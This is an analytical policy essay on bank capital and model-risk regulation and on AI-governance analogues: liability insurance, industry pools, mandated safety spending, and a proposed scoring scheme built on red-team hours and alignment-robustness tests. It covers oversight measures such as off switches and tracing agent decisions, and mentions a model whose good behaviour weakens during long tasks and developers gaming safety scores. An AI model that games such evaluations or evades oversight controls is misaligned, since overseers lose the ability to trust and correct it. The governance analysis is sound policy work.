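Regulators published three proposals in March 2026 to replace a 2023 plan that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 20%. One would give the largest banks a single set of standard weights and end the use of their own models for credit risk. Another would recalculate the surcharge on the most important banking groups, and the third would change the weights for most other banks. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), the three would together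 reduce required common equity by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for other banks with at least $100 billion of assets, and 7.8% for smaller ones. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to publish them, with Michael Barr, the former vice chair for supervision, voting against.

The weight on business loans would fall from 100% to 95%. The weight on a mortgage would depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and on whether the borrower needed rent from the property to repay it. If the weights on the example bank's mortgages averaged 40%, which is about what the agencies' assumptions imply, its risk-weighted assets would fall from $65 billion to $59.5 billion. Its ratio would rise from 10% to 10.9% with no change in its loans, borrowers or capital. It could then pay its shareholders about $550 million and still be at 10%.

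The agencies argue that the new weights would match risk more closely, and for mortgages this is convincing. A borrower who owes half the value of a house is less likely to default than one who owes 95%, and the bank can recover more of the loan by selling the house. Both loans currently get the same 50% weight if they are eligible. But matching weights to risk would mean higher weights for riskier loans as well as lower weights for safer ones, so it doesn't by itself explain why total requirements should fall.

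The proposal is stricter in one respect, because banks with at least $100 billion of assets would have to count in their capital unrealised gains and losses on bonds that they might sell, a change phased in over five years. The agencies estimate that this would raise these banks' requirements by 3.1%, while the new weights for most banks would lower them by 6.1%. The proposal would still leave out bonds that a bank says it will keep until they mature, which is how Silicon Valley Bank classified most of its bonds.

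Bowman told a House committee on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). Banks broadly support the rules but object to one new charge, according to *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a report on her testimony by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. A bank currently needs no capital for a credit line that it can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. The proposal would count 10% of these lines, so $20 billion of unused limits would add $2 billion to the assets that need capital. Banks say they would have to cut credit card lending. Regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis, when customers would need them most.

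Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, has sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman. It accuses her of meeting secretly with the heads of Wall Street banks to shape the proposals. The Federal Reserve has asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules aren't final, according to *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026).

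### What makes the ratio usable

Capital ratios depend on four features of banking that other industries may lack.

Most basically, bank capital requirements rely on a common unit. Loan defaults, falling bond prices and computer failures all cost a bank dollars, and its capital is also measured in dollars, so an accountant can subtract the losses from the capital.

Losses also have to happen often enough to estimate. Banks have made millions of mortgages, and some borrowers default even in good years, so regulators can check a 50% risk weight against decades of records. Estimates are much weaker for rare events, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, and for operational risk, where a few enormous losses matter most.

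Regulators must also be able to add up a bank's assets, so the rules give a business loan the same weight whatever else the bank owns. As a result, $50 billion lent to thousands of firms across the country counts the same as $50 billion lent to property developers in one city. The total is a useful measure of risk as long as most loans don't go bad together. When they might, regulators rely on stress tests and examiners to identify the additional risk.

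Finally, the owners must be able to pay for a large share of the losses. If the example bank lost 10% of its business loans, its owners would cover the whole $5 billion. If it lost $8 billion, they would cover $6.5 billion and others would cover the rest. Doubling the bank's capital to $13 billion would make the owners responsible for either loss in full, giving them good reason to prevent it. The same increase would do very little at a company that could cause $500 billion of damage, because its owners' share of the cost would rise only from 1.3% to 2.6%.

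## Operational and model risk: where banking's own measures break down

The largest losses from frauds, computer failures and fines are too rare and too varied for a bank to predict from its own records. International regulators let banks try for more than a decade, then replaced the banks' models with a simple formula. They set no standard capital requirement for the risk that a bank's own models are wrong, which they have also had trouble measuring.

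### Why operational losses are harder to predict than loan losses

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a clerk stealing, a trader hiding his bets, an outage stopping payments and a sales team misleading customers.

A lender knows roughly the most it can lose on a loan, because the loan has a face value. Operational losses have no such limit. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in the Singapore office of the British bank Barings, bankrupted the bank by losing £827 million on unauthorised bets. Barings's books had shown no asset of that size for a regulator to apply a risk weight to.

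Large operational losses also have little in common with one another, so a bank learns almost nothing about rogue traders from its records of card fraud. Managers can change the bank's controls in a few weeks, which makes old records a poor guide to future losses. Misconduct may also lead to losses years later. In 2014, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion over mortgage securities from before the financial crisis, many of them sold by companies it had since bought.

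Most of this risk also has no market price. Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* describes insurance as the only possible pricing tool, and insurers generally cover only a few parts of the risk, such as property damage, business interruption and directors' liability.

### The Advanced Measurement Approach

Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank capital, required banks to hold capital for operational risk and offered three ways to calculate it. The simplest set the amount at 15% of a bank's average gross income. The most ambitious, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), let a bank build its own model, which had to estimate the total annual loss that the bank would expect to exceed in only one year in a thousand.

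Banks needed only five years of their own loss records to do this, or three when they started. They combined these records with other banks' losses, experts' estimates of hypothetical disasters and assessments of their own controls. Euromoney notes that this approach required more judgement from banks than the others did, and that no single standard governed how they combined these sources.

Suppose that each year a bank suffers ten operational losses of at least $1 million, or about 10,000 in a thousand years. When a few losses are far larger than the rest, one loss usually accounts for nearly all the damage in a terrible year. The bank can therefore estimate the capital it needs by finding the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds, a shortcut called the single-loss approximation.

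Large operational losses often seem to follow a power law, in which the share of losses bigger than *x* is (*x* ÷ $1 million) raised to the power −1/ξ. A higher ξ means that very large losses are more common. If ξ is 0.5, one loss in 100 exceeds $10 million, and if ξ is 1, one in ten does. A capital requirement that covers all but one loss in 10,000 is $1 million × 10,000^ξ.

| Value of ξ | Capital required |
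|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 million |
| 0.8 | $1.6 billion |
| 0.9 | $4 billion |
| 1.0 | $10 billion |
| 1.2 | $63 billion |

A small change in ξ can therefore determine whether a bank is able to cover the charge. The example bank in the previous section had $6.5 billion of capital. The charge would take a quarter of that at ξ = 0.8 and exceed the full amount at ξ = 1.0.

Five years of records would give the bank 50 losses from which to estimate ξ. If the true value were 0.8, about 95% of such samples would produce an estimate between 0.58 and 1.02, and the capital requirement could be anywhere from $0.2 billion to $12 billion. Halving the error in ξ would take 20 years of records. Half the time, the largest of the 50 losses would be less than about $31 million, so the model would be extrapolating to a loss some 50 times bigger than any the bank had seen. These figures also assume that losses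 follow a power law, which nobody could confirm from 50 losses.

Adding other banks' losses is of limited help. If the bank's own records gave an estimate of 0.8, adding a single $1 billion loss from a competitor would raise the estimate to 0.92 and triple the capital requirement to $4.8 billion. Bank staff had to decide whether such a loss was relevant, and the higher capital requirement gave them an obvious reason to exclude it.

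When the tail parameter ξ is 1 or greater, the formula gives an infinite average loss. No bank can lose an infinite amount, so the formula must fail above some loss size, but a short loss record isn't enough to determine that size.

### Basel's replacement formula

American regulators allowed the largest US banks to start setting their capital with these models in 2014, when the Basel Committee was already losing faith in them. The Committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, said that opinions of the AMA largely pointed the same way, according to *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling* in the trade publication Risk.net. In March 2016 the Committee proposed to abolish the AMA. *BCBS D355*, the Open Risk Manual's summary of the proposal, attributes this to the approach's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' capital requirements hard to compare.

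The law firm Shearman & Sterling noted that the replacement would involve no modelling and draw on banks' financial statements. In the final version, from December 2017, a bank adds up its interest, fee and trading business to get a "business indicator", a measure of size. It multiplies the first €1 billion by 12%, the next €29 billion by 15% and anything above that by 18%. A bank with an indicator of €5 billion starts with a charge of €720 million.

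The formula then adjusts the charge for the bank's average annual losses over the past ten years. This bank's charge would be exactly €720 million if its losses had averaged €48 million a year. It would be 24% higher if they had averaged twice as much, and 46% lower if the bank had no losses. National regulators can switch off this adjustment, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*.

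*Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) criticises the proposed formula as unstable, insensitive to risk and "superadditive", meaning that a merged bank needs more capital than its parts did. The final version kept some of these faults. Before any adjustment for losses, two banks with business indicators of €1 billion each would need €240 million of capital in total, but €270 million if they merged. A single €480 million fraud could raise the capital charge of a bank with a €5 billion indicator by 24% for ten years, after which the charge would drop back all at once. The Committee could reply that large banks have lost more relative to their size, which would justify the higher rates but not the sudden drop.

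Risk.net's *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* reports that some practitioners saw the withdrawal as a "tantrum-like reaction" that the evidence did not support. They were right that the formula ignores much of what a careful bank does. Two banks with the same income and past losses face the same charge, even if one has since rebuilt its security and the other has dismissed half its auditors. But the AMA responded to differences in risk only through numbers that banks could not estimate, so it was much less precise than it appeared.

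Banks have kept some of the models. According to Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, they planned to use them for "Pillar 2" capital, the extra amount a bank and its supervisors agree it needs beyond the standard minimum. A model can be useful there because supervisors can question its assumptions.

The United States has not yet completed the change. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* (2026), the largest banking groups still calculate operational risk under the old advanced rules. But Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* notes that for most of the very largest groups, the standard calculation is the stricter of the two, and it includes no charge for operational risk. The operational risk estimate therefore often makes no difference to those groups' minimum capital requirement, though the risk still affects their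 buffers because the Federal Reserve's stress test covers some operational losses.

The March 2026 capital proposals would end banks' use of their own models for operational risk and put a standard charge into a single calculation. Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework* lists simplicity and comparability between banks among the proposals' aims. The Basel Committee gave much the same reasons ten years earlier.

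### The London Whale

A bank also relies on models to set limits on its traders, price its loans and detect fraud. Model risk is the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The best-known case cost JPMorgan Chase at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its London traders, Bruno Iksil, built up such large positions in credit derivatives (contracts that pay out when borrowers default) that other traders called him the London Whale. The office measured its risk with "value at risk", the loss it expected to exceed on only one day in 20. In January 2012 this figure went above the office's limit, and at the end of the month the office adopted a new model that roughly halved it. JPMorgan first reported that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it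 went back to the old model and raised the reported average to $129 million.

JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in January 2013, found that staff ran the new model by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One spreadsheet divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model measured. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model in a hurry and with too little testing, while the office was pressing for a lower figure. A Senate inquiry later found that the OCC had received reports of breached limits and had not followed them up.

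Iksil's managers had other warnings, including mounting losses, and might have ignored a correct risk figure too. But the faulty new model removed one warning while the positions were growing fastest, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

### SR 11-7 and independent challenge

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan changed its model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on preventing this kind of failure, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, generally for banks with at least $1 billion of assets. Its text appears in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

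The agencies named two main sources of model risk. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it wasn't designed to do. A model of mortgage defaults built on years of rising house prices, for example, might work well until prices fell.

The agencies' main remedy was "effective challenge", in which informed people who did not build a model criticise it and can get it changed. These critics need the technical knowledge to find faults, a reason to look for them, and enough standing in the bank to make others act. The agencies suggested separating them from the developers and paying them in ways that don't discourage criticism.

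Banks were also supposed to validate their models by checking the theory and data behind them, monitoring them in use and comparing their predictions with outcomes. Because validation could not eliminate model risk, the agencies advised banks to limit how they used models and to prefer cautious estimates.

JPMorgan's reviewers could have found the error in the spreadsheet, but they lacked the time and standing to resist a business that wanted a lower number. The agencies had warned that a model's users rarely question a result that benefits them. A bank could therefore have the required reviewers and still approve a bad model.

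The guidance set no capital charge for model risk. It did not bind banks as a regulation would, but examiners treated it almost as a rule. The Government Accountability Office later concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

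| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory or assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules no longer count |
| Harm | Financial loss, bad decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks most affected | In the FDIC's version, generally those with at least $1 billion of assets | Those with more than $30 billion |
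| Challenge by independent experts | A guiding principle, with advice on separation and pay | Still part of sound practice; the quality of a review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Failure to comply | Examiners often objected | Examiners will not criticise a bank for it |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention, but examiners came to apply it to AI | Outside its scope |

JPMorgan's spreadsheets would still count as a model, because they carried out a statistical calculation. The agencies also kept the advice to compare predictions with outcomes. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in an unsafe or unsound practice. But the OCC and the FDIC now define such practices more narrowly, so an examiner who found an untested model at a healthy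 bank would often have little basis for enforcement.

The most striking change is that the agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a system that estimates a borrower's chance of default. Banks therefore had no interagency advice on validating an AI agent that could move customers' money.

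In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Bowman defended the change, arguing that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose. She said that new technology might need a different approach, and expected banks to use their other risk controls in the meantime. Shannon Kelly, a former regulator who now advises on model risk, also welcomed the new guidance in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*. Kelly thinks it has ended "check-box" validations that protected banks from examiners more than from losses. In Kelly's view, a bank must now work out when its model would fail instead of running a standard set of tests.

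Kelly still wants independent testing of AI. Banks usually buy AI from outside companies that keep their training data and algorithms secret, so each bank struggles to validate what it buys. She suggests that a non-profit self-regulatory body could inspect the systems under strict confidentiality and certify them for everyone. Banks would still have to test how they used the systems.

In American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), a critic agrees that the old framework fitted large language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The old guidance assumed that a named person owned each model and another validated it. But AI agents may pass work to one another, so that one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input and nobody clearly owns the result. The objection to the gap is sound, but it would not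 have justified keeping the old guidance for AI, because validating each agent separately could still miss mistakes passed between them.

### What the agencies have done about AI since

In March 2021 the agencies requested comments on how banks used and controlled AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). In April 2026 they promised another request, this time covering generative and agentic systems.

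Examiners have questioned banks individually about AI. By June they were asking about customers' data, outside suppliers, and whether staff could shut a system down, according to a Reuters report carried in The Daily Record, *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. They were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. By October they were asking about the limits on AI agents, whether banks could trace agents' decisions, and whether they used Chinese models, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

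The FDIC has asked for advice on its examinations of banks' computer systems. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency wants to help examiners distinguish unsafe adoption of new technology from controlled experiments.

The OCC went furthest, issuing a framework for its examiners on 4 November titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary uses of AI in banks, mainly generative and agentic systems, and not only machines far more capable than people.

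Examiners are to review 16 topics, including what a system may do, who oversees it and how the bank would recover from a failure. The OCC asks them to match the strength of controls to the possible consequences of a failure rather than to the system's technical sophistication. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the OCC's example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

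The OCC's framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. AI that makes credit decisions in real time belongs in the most critical tier, and AI that helps a human underwriter belongs in the next one down. The examiner weighs how much damage a mistake could do, whether the bank could reverse it and how freely the system acts. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC does not require a scoring formula or attach fixed controls to each tier.

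According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that the old method of validation, testing a system once, may not be enough if the system's answers vary or its supplier keeps changing it. A bank might approve a customer-service assistant in March and find in June that an update has made it promise refunds the bank does not offer.

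The framework partly fills the gap that critics complained about, but it is advice to examiners and creates no new requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. If an examiner found a payment agent with no reliable off switch, the examiner would still need existing law to make the bank add one.

### What regulators gained and lost by giving up measurement

Regulators responded to the limits of measurement by adopting a crude charge for operational risk that every bank can calculate, and rules about process for model risk, such as who should check a model and how. They loosened the model risk rules in 2026.

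The case for the crude charge is strong. A bank can't lower it by choosing a more favorable statistical distribution, and an outsider can check it against published accounts. It also avoids false confidence, which can do harm, as it did at JPMorgan when the bank's reported risk fell by half but its actual risk did not. A regulator who can't tell whether a bank needs $0.2 billion or $12 billion of capital may reasonably settle for a rough measure that applies to every bank.

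Capital rules for operational risk do little to reward banks for preventing a disaster that has not yet happened. A bank that spends $50 million on better fraud controls may see little change in its capital charge for years, and none where the national regulator ignores past losses. Managers still gain if the controls prevent fraud, but their incentive to invest in them is weaker.

Officials can check whether a bank follows process rules before anything goes wrong. For example, an examiner can find out whether a bank has tested its off switch without knowing how likely the bank is to need it. Process rules also survive changes in technology better than formulas do. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (American Banker, 2026) argues that AI is changing too quickly for any fixed framework to keep up.

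But a bank can satisfy a rule about process on paper, as JPMorgan's model review showed, and no numerical threshold requires supervisors to act. A legal deadline applies when a bank's capital drops below 2% of its assets, but when a bank has overruled its model reviewers in every dispute for a year, an examiner who wants to act must first persuade senior colleagues that serious harm is likely. The same discretion contributed to the delays at Silicon Valley Bank.

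The OCC's tiers suggest a middle course, because an official can often judge what a system can do, and whether anyone could undo its actions, without estimating how likely it is to go wrong. A legislature could attach fixed duties to each tier, such as human approval for payments above a certain size, which would give examiners firmer rules to enforce.

The crude charge would be harder to apply to AI developers. It works tolerably for banks because regulators have years of loss records from many banks, and because a bank with more business usually has more that can go wrong. Calder AI, the fictional laboratory, would have no customers while it trained its first model, so a charge based on income would be zero in the year when the laboratory's security mattered most.

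## Looking for an AI equivalent of bank capital

A capital rule for AI developers would need a base other than income. Bank capital ratios work because regulators can count losses in dollars, estimate them from long records, add them up across a bank and make the owners pay a large share. The table compares four possible substitutes against these criteria.

| Candidate | Common unit | Records good enough to set the level | Adds up across a company | Owners can pay for the harm |
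|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for harm done: equity, bonds, insurance or an industry pool | Dollars | Only for small and medium harms | Not if one fault hits many customers at once | Up to what they own or insure |
| A fixed share of staff, computing or spending for safety | Dollars or hours, which count effort and not danger | No | Yes | It pays for prevention only |
| A risk score for each model | Invented units | No | Not when models work together | No |
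| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | None | No | No | No |

### Making developers pay for the harm they cause

The most direct copy of the bank rule would set a minimum ratio of equity to assets. If Calder's investors supplied its whole $2 billion as equity and the company borrowed nothing, its equity would be 100% of its assets, compared with 6.5% at the example bank, but its model would be no less able to help someone design a pathogen. Accountants usually treat research as a cost, so Calder would use up nearly all its equity by the end of its second year, when its first model would probably be in use. A rule that it must always keep, say, $1 billion unspent would work better, because people it harmed could at least collect that much.

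Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company takes too little care. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. In Shavell's model, the socially best spending on care, *x*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that spending and *h* is the harm. A company whose assets, *y*, are smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.

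Suppose an AGI developer could spend $40 million on a security programme that would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The programme would prevent $250 million of harm on average, far more than it costs. But if the developer has $2 billion to lose, the programme saves it only $10 million on average, so the developer is better off financially taking the risk.

The problem is smaller if courts hold companies liable only for negligence, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. If a developer with $5 billion were liable for every accident, the programme would save it $25 million on average, which isn't enough to justify the cost. If the programme let the developer escape liability altogether, it would save $50 million, and the developer would pay for the programme. This works only if developers know what courts will count as proper care, and courts have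 barely begun to decide that for AI.

Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) used $20 billion as a test, because that is about the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Trout worried more about start-ups, whose main assets are algorithms, brands and staff who can leave. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, but by October 2026 it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

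A developer's valuation would shrink after a disaster, and victims would have to share what remained with other creditors. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. No developer could pay for the worst disasters anyway. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses alone.

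A legislature could require companies to have either minimum assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that an asset requirement keeps out the companies with the least to lose. It also keeps out some whose work would be worth the risk, so the best minimum is lower than the full possible harm. In his model, the requirement does not make the remaining companies more careful. He cites a model by Rohan Pitchford that is closer to how bank capital works, in which the rule makes owners put more of their own money into the company and they take more care as a result.

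Compulsory insurance can give a company more reason to be careful than an asset requirement does, but only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 of assets gains $100 by cutting the chance of a large accident by 0.1 percentage points. If he must carry $500,000 of insurance and his premium reflects his behaviour, he gains $500. If the insurer can't observe his behaviour, the insurance removes much of his reason to be careful, and an asset requirement may be better. Insurance would have to be compulsory because judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have paid.

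### What insurers sell now

Insurers cover some everyday failures of AI but avoid the disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialist policies pay up to $50 million for failures such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. General insurers have been pulling back from AI. Since January 2026, standard wording has let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, and regulators have approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms filed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some losses, expressly exclude others, and may have to pay for still others under old policies that never mention AI.

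Developers struggle to buy enough insurance. The insurance broker Aon said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity to cover model providers, according to The Stack. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with OpenAI's policy put its cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though another person said it was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay, partly from its own funds, in a single copyright settlement, according to Econofact.

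OpenAI has considered setting up a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set money aside, but it keeps the risk within the group and has no independent reason to check the parent's safety. Trout would therefore require developers to insure against catastrophes and forbid them to use their own captives to do so.

If insurers could price a developer's risk, the premium would be a market version of a risk weight. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that insurers lack a proven way to get from a test score to the frequency of losses, then to their size and finally to a price. An AI system's error rate changes with the test set, the tester and the model version, whereas a hurricane policy can pay out based on a public weather station's reading. Some insurers also run the tests themselves, so the results aren't independent.

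Trout and colleagues agree that loss records will always lag behind the technology, but think insurers could use forward-looking tests instead, as they do when they hire people to attack a client's computers. The researchers expect cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the forecast is more about businesses that use AI agents than about developers' catastrophic risks.

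Another weakness of compulsory insurance is that insurers can withdraw coverage. After 11 September 2001, they excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms of their bank loans, and Trout and colleagues note that this grounded flights and halted major construction projects. If an AI charter required insurance, a disaster at one developer could lead insurers to stop covering all the others, which would then be unable to keep their charters.

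### A pool like the nuclear industry's

American reactor owners get round this by insuring one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, for a total of about $15 billion. A court can add 5% to each owner's share, and beyond that Congress decides whether to provide more. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

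When the Act began, insurers had almost no record of reactor accidents. They could enter the market because the law limited what they and the owners would have to pay. An industry can therefore arrange insurance for rare disasters without first measuring the risk, but this leaves the largest losses with the public.

Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual insurer for frontier developers, with the government covering losses above the pool's limit. Members would have good reason to inspect one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. But five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the reactor owners' pool, and if the company at fault went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each. Inspections would also reveal their security and training methods to direct competitors, which is less of a concern for electricity companies that serve different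 regions. Nor would a pool like the reactor owners' measure each member's risk, because every reactor owes the same maximum share whether its operator is careful or careless.

Catastrophe bonds might supply the measure. Investors buy the bond and receive high interest, but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If they demanded three percentage points more interest than a safe bond pays, they would be estimating the expected annual loss at no more than 3%. Trout and colleagues doubt that this price would mean much, because investors know far less than developers do, and someone would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond.

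The Common Dreams piece objects that bonds, insurance and capital all assume a company can pay for the harm afterwards, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe. The objection is right about compensation but overlooks incentives, since a developer that stands to lose $20 billion has some reason to prevent even worse disasters too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would strengthen that incentive by letting courts award extra damages for near misses, while the company can still pay. Courts would then have to estimate how bad a near miss might have been, which brings back the measurement problem.

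### Fixed shares for safety

A legislature could avoid having to put a price on harm by requiring developers to devote a fixed share of their staff time, computing power or budget to safety. At 10%, Calder would have to spend $70 million on safety in its first year. An auditor could check the figure every quarter, and the obligation would grow with the company, unlike the flat minimum capital of 1864. The requirement would also limit growth much as bank capital does, since a developer that wanted to double its research would have to find more safety researchers first.

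Such a rule has an economic rationale. Trout argues that developers underinvest in safety research because they pay for it up front while their competitors share the benefits. A minimum would make every developer contribute.

Deciding what counts as safety spending would be difficult. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so Calder could label $50 million of ordinary product work as safety and add only $20 million. The required share also has no known relation to the danger. A bank regulator can check whether 8% would have covered past losses, but nobody has records that would show whether 10% of an AI budget is too little or too much. A developer spending $20 billion would have to spend $2 billion of it on safety, although it might need much the same defences against a foreign intelligence service as Calder, which would have to spend only $70 million.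 A company could also spend the required amount in good faith and still spend it badly.

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible for that research less than a year later. The pledged amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips.

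### Mehta's three scores

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Pranav Mehta, July 2026) is the most detailed attempt at an AI version of risk weights. Its scheme covers the models that developers use inside their own companies, and would start as a voluntary pilot that could later become law. A risky score would lead to a "buffer" of restrictions and extra checks, not money.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

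ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach on the same scale, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its faults:

CRTH = the sum of *h* × *i* × *a* for each group of testers

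Here *h* is hours worked, *i* is the testers' independence from the developer, and *a* is their access to the model, which ranges from 0.2 for testers who can only send it questions to 1 for testers who can study its internal workings. Mehta calls these access weights placeholders.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. It combines results from a standing set of tests of whether, under pressure, the model still refuses dangerous requests, follows rules and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta gives no formula for combining the results.

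Mehta's worked example is Model X, an agent that about 400 researchers use inside a large laboratory. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has broad access to tools and persistent memory but can't release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Few people use it, but it can write to the system that feeds code into the company's products, so its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central ECAR estimate is 3.15 × 10²⁵. Mehta instead uses the top of both ranges, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, because the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do. Using the top of the ranges in such cases is the best idea in the scheme, because a company that hides information gets a worse score.

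| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Mehta's illustrative top tier starts at an ECAR of 5 × 10²⁵ and requires at least 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. Model X is in that tier but has too few hours, and its ARS is only 0.62 because its good behaviour weakens during long tasks. The laboratory would have to isolate it from most of the network, stop it writing to the product system until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an outside evaluation.

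The restrictions are sensible, and an examiner could check all of them. The scores are less convincing because the laboratory could reach 1,000 hours by having nine of its own staff attack the model for a month, without any more outside testing. Mehta says a pilot should discount hours spent repeating old attacks, but that would help only if someone could tell a repeated attack from a new one.

Mehta would also regulate whole laboratories, designating some as Systemically Important AI Institutions, a category modeled on the stricter tier for the largest banks. A laboratory would qualify if its capabilities, its computing power or other companies' dependence on it meant that its failure could damage the whole industry. Its requirements would rise with its overall size, regardless of how any single model scored. The European Union's AI Act has a simpler test for models. It presumes that a general-purpose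 model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), and Model X used 30 times that many.

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail. The industry might capture the regulator, or the government might use its access to spy on developers and punish those it dislikes. Compliance costs might protect the largest companies, other countries might not take part, and strict rules might slow useful research or drive it underground. Developers might also race to finish a model before the requirements tighten. Mehta thinks the most important structural danger is that developers will improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks did with their own risk models. Basel regulators responded by requiring that the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models be at least 72.5% of the figure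 from the standard method. For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits.

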